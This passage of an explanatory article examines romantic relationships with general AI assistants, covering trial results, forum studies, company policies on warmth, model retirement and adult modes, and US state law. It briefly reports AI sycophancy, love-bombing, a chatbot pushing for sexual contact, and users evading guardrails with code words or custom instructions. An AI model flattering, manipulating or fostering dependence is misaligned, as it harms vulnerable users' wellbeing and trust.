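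The trial also offers evidence on some of the steps in members' stories. Talking about personal matters instead of policy raised reliance on the AI by 8.6 points and made people more comfortable disclosing things about themselves. Part of the difference in reliance is unsurprising, because the measure includes acting on the AI's advice, and people get more advice they can act on when they discuss their own problems than when they debate policy. Fang and colleagues found no significant effect of personal conversation on emotional dependence, a separate measure.

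The chatbot's memory mattered less than forum members' accounts suggest. Participants easily noticed when the chatbot remembered them, but memory had no clear effect on most measures. It slightly increased how much they saw the chatbot as a friend and perceived AI as conscious. Even without memory, the relationship-seeking versions seemed more personalised than the colder ones. But four weeks of short chats may be too little to test the kind of shared history that forum members document and back up.

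Liking and attachment also diverged over the month. In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Sadness at the end of conversations rose over the same period, mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Kirk and colleagues see a possible sign of dependence in the 23% of people who came to want the AI more while liking it less. That share isn't striking in itself, because about 28% would have been in that group if the two changes were unrelated, given how many people's wanting rose and how many people's liking fell. The comparison between versions is more informative, and suggests one additional case for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

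The trial didn't measure romance. Participants talked on a schedule about assigned subjects, and on average they still saw the AI as more of a tool than a friend. The researchers could control how warm the chatbot was but not how many other people participants had to talk to, so the results don't show how much Claude's manner and a lack of other company each contribute to a relationship like Vera's.

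## What does the finding mean for companies that make general assistants?

Unlike the maker of an AI girlfriend app, a company that sells a general assistant can't tell from the product's purpose which users may end up in a relationship with it. Asking people at sign-up won't help much either, because they may not intend to start one. Suppose a user named Nora signs up for a chatbot in January and truthfully says she wants it to make her work emails less blunt. By March she is telling it about the manager who receives them. In May she gives it a name, and in July she tells it that she loves it and gets an affectionate reply.

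### Benefits and harms

Whether a company should try to prevent these relationships depends partly on how they affect people. In the Reddit study, Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that 25.4% of posts described a clear net benefit to the writer's life, 3.0% a clear net harm and 2.4% a mixture. The other 69% or so contained no overall assessment. Among the posts that did, about 83% were positive and 10% negative.

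| Reported in the post | Share of all posts |
|---|---|
| Less loneliness | 12.2% |
| Support available at any time | 11.9% |
| Better mental health | 6.2% |
| Help through a crisis | 4.2% |
| Emotional dependence | 9.5% |
| Confusion about what is real | 4.6% |
| Avoiding relationships with people | 4.3% |
| Damaged relationships with family or friends | 2.1% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 1.7% |

These figures probably make AI companions look better than they are, since the sample favours happy stories. The researchers also write that 71.0% of users reported no negative effects, but this only means that their posts didn't mention any, and someone sharing an anniversary picture has little reason to list the drawbacks.

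Benefit and dependence can also occur together. One member with borderline personality disorder found conversation with people exhausting, and said talking to a companion called Solin left more energy for human friends. Another panicked at the thought of losing a companion and conceded that this might be emotional dependence, "but I don't care". The young adults Chen and Hiniker interviewed reported better wellbeing and fewer symptoms of mental illness, but said the relationship was like a drug they couldn't quit.

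Pataranutaporn and colleagues recommend that developers preserve a companion's continuity when models change and prevent manipulative behaviour such as love-bombing (overwhelming someone with affection) or encouraging isolation. They oppose blanket restrictions, which they think could remove real support without stopping the behaviour that hurts people. Some members also worried about manipulation, which came up in 2.3% of posts. One said a chatbot had abruptly started pushing for flirtation and sexual contact. In a March 2026 account of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI committed to optimising responses for users' benefit and not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them.

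### Making the chatbot less affectionate

A company can act earliest by changing how its chatbot normally talks to users. When Nora complains about her manager in March, the chatbot could sympathise without claiming to have missed her. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, described roughly this aim for the company in the essay *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*. She wrote that ChatGPT's default personality should be warm and helpful without seeking an emotional bond, and that it should have no invented past, romantic interests or fear of death, because these would invite "unhealthy dependence and confusion".

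Ordinary users may lose little from a colder assistant, since people in the trial by Kirk and colleagues found the colder versions about as helpful as the warmer ones.

But a default applies only when the user hasn't asked for something else. Ayrin created Leo by asking for him, and Nora could do the same in May. To stop them, the company would have to refuse their requests, as OpenAI does with teenagers. Constantin (2026) reported in *ChatGPT for Teens* that the teen version launched in August 2026 uses no romantic language and doesn't imply that it has feelings. OpenAI applies this version to every user it detects as under 18.

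In *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, the technology writer Mike Elgan (2026) argues that the teen version shows OpenAI can switch the harmful features off, and that it keeps them on for adults because they are profitable. The launch does show that OpenAI was willing to write such a rule, but an adult has a stronger claim than a 14-year-old to choose an unusual relationship, so the different treatment doesn't prove a profit motive. Announcing a rule also doesn't show that the product is safe. Seven weeks after the launch, the child safety group Common Sense Media called the teen version an unacceptable risk. It had failed in five key areas, according to Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*.

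Sherry Turkle, an MIT sociologist, objects to chatbots saying "I", a more basic feature than flirtation. "Using the first person is the original sin of chatbots," Turkle told the Harvard Gazette in *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What's the harm?* (Perfas, 2026). Turkle argues that the word "I" implies there is someone there when there isn't. A person can have a wonderful conversation with ChatGPT, but afterwards "it doesn't care if you cook pasta or kill yourself". Steven Levy's October 2026 Wired interview with Turkle, which MIT News summarised, carried the corresponding proposal as its headline, *Maybe Chatbots Shouldn't Get to Say 'I' or 'Me'*.

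Dropping "I" is appealing in practice because it would apply from Nora's first email, without anyone having to work out whether she was becoming attached. The usual objection is that people will treat chatbots as human anyway. The Common Reader's *Artificial Intimacy*, an essay sympathetic to the proposal, gives Turkle's answer that people who name a car are projecting onto an inanimate object, whereas a chatbot behaves in ways that make people feel heard and even loved.

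That answer also suggests the proposal's weakness. If the behaviour makes people feel loved, a chatbot that remembered Nora's bad week and asked about it could have much the same effect without the pronoun. Neither of the large trials of chatbots' manner tested the pronoun separately. Another possible drawback, which Amanda Askell, who leads work on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, has warned about, is that a chatbot designed to be more like a tool might fail to push back on bad ideas or dangerous requests.

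Turkle says that people are "biologically wired" to respond to an "I". That response needn't depend on a false belief, so forum members who fell in love fully aware that they were talking to code don't necessarily refute Turkle. If Turkle is right, reminding Nora that she is talking to a machine would do little, and changing how the machine talks might do more.

Turkle worries more broadly about relationships with people. In the podcast interview *Artificial Intimacy Is Changing Who We Are* (Hayes, 2026), Turkle says that "we start to judge our human interactions by what the chatbot can deliver". Turkle also calls it a myth that people use chatbots to practise for difficult conversations, because the chatbot's total acceptance makes talking to it an end in itself.

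The evidence on how AI romance affects human relationships is mixed. Some of Chen and Hiniker's participants learned social skills and became more willing to wait for a partner who would treat them well. Participants also became less interested in human romance. On the forum, 3.1% of posts described better relationships with people, 2.0% damaged ones and 4.0% a neutral or mixed effect. About nine in ten posts didn't mention the subject, so these figures can't settle the question.

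### Noticing a bond as it forms

A company could instead leave the chatbot's manner alone and watch for signs of dependence. In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests it runs before releasing a model. It also revised its Model Spec to say explicitly that the model should support and respect users' real-world relationships. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*, OpenAI trained ChatGPT to recognise when someone treats it as a primary source of emotional support, and to encourage that person to turn to other people and professional help.

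OpenAI reported that the updated GPT-5 met the company's own standard in 97% of a set of difficult conversations about emotional reliance, compared with 50% for the previous version. This automated test shows that the model's replies changed, but it didn't measure whether anyone became less dependent.

Anthropic takes a similar approach. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, allows the model to give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

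Detecting dependence is harder than responding to it in a test. Nothing in Nora's January emails would reveal it, and a "thank you" in February is ordinary politeness. The signs appear over months, so the company would have to analyse her conversations together, including some very private ones.

It would also flag many people wrongly, because strong attachment is rare among users as a whole. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be 1,500 people in every million. Suppose that a detector caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else:

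correct flags = 1,500 × 0.90 = 1,350

false flags = 998,500 × 0.01 = 9,985

Only about one flag in eight would be correct. A false flag matters little if the chatbot just asks whether Nora has talked to a friend about her manager, but much more if it refuses to continue.

TechRadar's commentary *OpenAI's high-minded approach to AI-human relationships ignores reality* recommends that ChatGPT suggest a break to someone who talks to it for hours a day as if to a partner, and that a chatbot engaged in romantic role-play remind the person that it is a bot. The writer favours these gentle measures and thinks banning romance would probably backfire.

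Many people with companions say that existing guardrails are harsh. In the Toronto study, Lee and colleagues heard from people who described their companions as "lobotomized" or "censored". One felt mocked for oversharing, and another said the changes had taken away their ability to self-manage. Some suspected that the guardrails existed to protect companies from liability. A post in the MIT data shows how badly someone might take a standard suggestion to talk to other people. Its writer used a companion to help prevent suicide and self-harm, and said that when they last opened up to real people, those people abandoned them before a suicide attempt. Such a person may urgently need professional help, but a chatbot that abruptly withdraws could remove the only support they are using.

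Guardrails are also easy to get around. One person in the Toronto study used "glow" as a code word for "love". Others added a note to their custom instructions saying that they knew the relationship was a simulation, or moved the companion to another company's chatbot. Several praised Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, for its lack of guardrails. If Nora's assistant turned cold in July, she might take her chat logs to a product with fewer protections. But the Toronto interviewees were unusually attached, so their persistence doesn't show that a milder response would fail with someone who has only just started saying good night to a chatbot.

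### Changing and retiring models

Suppose Nora's relationship continues into August, when the company replaces the model. She may find that the chatbot has the same name but no longer makes the same jokes. This happened to many ChatGPT users on 7 August 2025, when OpenAI gave little warning before replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5. "I am grieving because they are nothing like themselves on GPT-5," one forum member wrote. Another reported that GPT-5 had said it was not the same being and wouldn't pretend to be.

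OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. One member applied for 13-hour shifts to afford the subscription and get a companion back. Of the posts that Pataranutaporn and colleagues grouped under model updates and loss, about 27% (some 68 posts) were mainly about rupture and bereavement. The researchers' example of emotional dependence is a member who felt that "a good friend had died" when a companion was taken away. Part of the 9.5% dependence figure may therefore reflect distress caused by a company's decision.

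To measure the effect on the forum's mood, Lee and colleagues scored the words in each day's posts and comments for valence (how pleasant they are) and dominance (how much control they convey), then compared the trends before and after GPT-5's release. Valence had been rising by 0.00017 a day and afterwards fell by 0.00033 a day. Dominance also went from rising to falling. The immediate drop was small, so the forum seems to have become gloomier gradually. Posts sharing pictures and creative prompts became much less common, while discussion of platform updates kept growing.

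The change of model probably contributed, but the time series can't isolate its effect. The forum was growing quickly, and OpenAI introduced its measures on emotional reliance during the same autumn. The researchers also combined the forum's most popular posts with its newest ones, so everyday complaints may be better represented in the later months, which would make the decline look steeper. Some people preferred the new model, including one who said their companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic".

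In February 2026, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good, after about two weeks' notice. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that is likely to be hundreds of thousands of people.

Longer notice, a period with both models available and an easy way to export a companion's instructions and memories would all make a retirement less abrupt. Members already keep their own backups and rewrite instructions for the new model. But preserving a companion's personality is harder to justify when that personality is part of the problem. Lee and colleagues note GPT-4o's high rate of sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement. If Nora loves her companion because it always takes her side against her manager, the company can't both correct that habit and give her back the same companion.

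### Allowing romance for adults

OpenAI also considered a more permissive approach. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT would "treat adult users like adults" and allow erotica for age-verified users. The company delayed the feature twice, then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 after staff, advisers and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The main worries were unhealthy attachment and minors' exposure to sexual content, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT*, which cites the Financial Times. Android Authority reported that OpenAI wanted to research the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. The feature still had no launch date in September 2026, according to the Brazilian newspaper Crítica's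 *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

An adult mode would have suited Ayrin better than Nora. Nora would have had no reason to turn it on in January, and by the time she wanted it, she would already have been attached. The mode was also aimed at sex, but sexual or intimate connection was the main motivation in only 3.2% of forum members' posts, compared with 23.3% for romantic companionship.

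A setting for romance itself would be more relevant. Someone who chose it could get a stable character, clear information about future model changes and occasional questions about how the relationship was affecting the rest of their life. The company could then keep the ordinary assistant more reserved while still giving Nora an alternative. But offering the setting would advertise AI romance to people who hadn't considered it, and would give the company a reason to profit from users' attachment. One forum member already feared that companies would keep raising prices until the relationship became unaffordable.

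Pataranutaporn and colleagues would probably be more sympathetic to such a setting than Turkle. They stress that members see these relationships as their own choice, and argue that protection should help people make informed decisions without prescribing what kind of relationship they have. That argument is strongest for somebody who has lived with an AI companion for a year and knows what it can and can't offer. It is weaker at the start, because a person who doesn't realise that a bond is forming can't yet decide whether they want it. Turkle is also concerned about a society that cuts funding for therapy and social work and then offers lonely people a chatbot. Choosing the chatbot can be reasonable if it is the best support available, but those people still deserve better options.

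### What the law covers

Like companies, lawmakers find it hard to decide which products count as companions. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, defines a companion chatbot mainly by what it can do. It covers AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many interactions. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance. General assistants have other uses too, so the law probably covers them even if their makers don't call them companions.

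New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, applies to systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering past conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. Nora's chatbot may do all of this by July, but its maker could argue that it had designed an assistant. California's emphasis on capability is a better fit for relationships that begin unintentionally.

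Even where these laws apply, they require little that would affect Nora. California makes companies disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and New York requires regular reminders, but Nora has known since January that her chatbot is artificial. Both states also require procedures for dealing with suicidal users, and California adds protections for minors. Neither law requires a company to respond to an adult's emotional dependence or give notice before retiring a model.

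Pataranutaporn and colleagues, writing while California's law was still a bill, want rules aimed at specific conduct, such as exploiting vulnerable users or deliberately making them dependent. Such a rule could apply to a company that trained its chatbot to plead with people who tried to leave. It would be hard to apply to Nora's case, in which the chatbot's friendly default manner and her own encouragement led to a romance that neither she nor anyone at the company planned.
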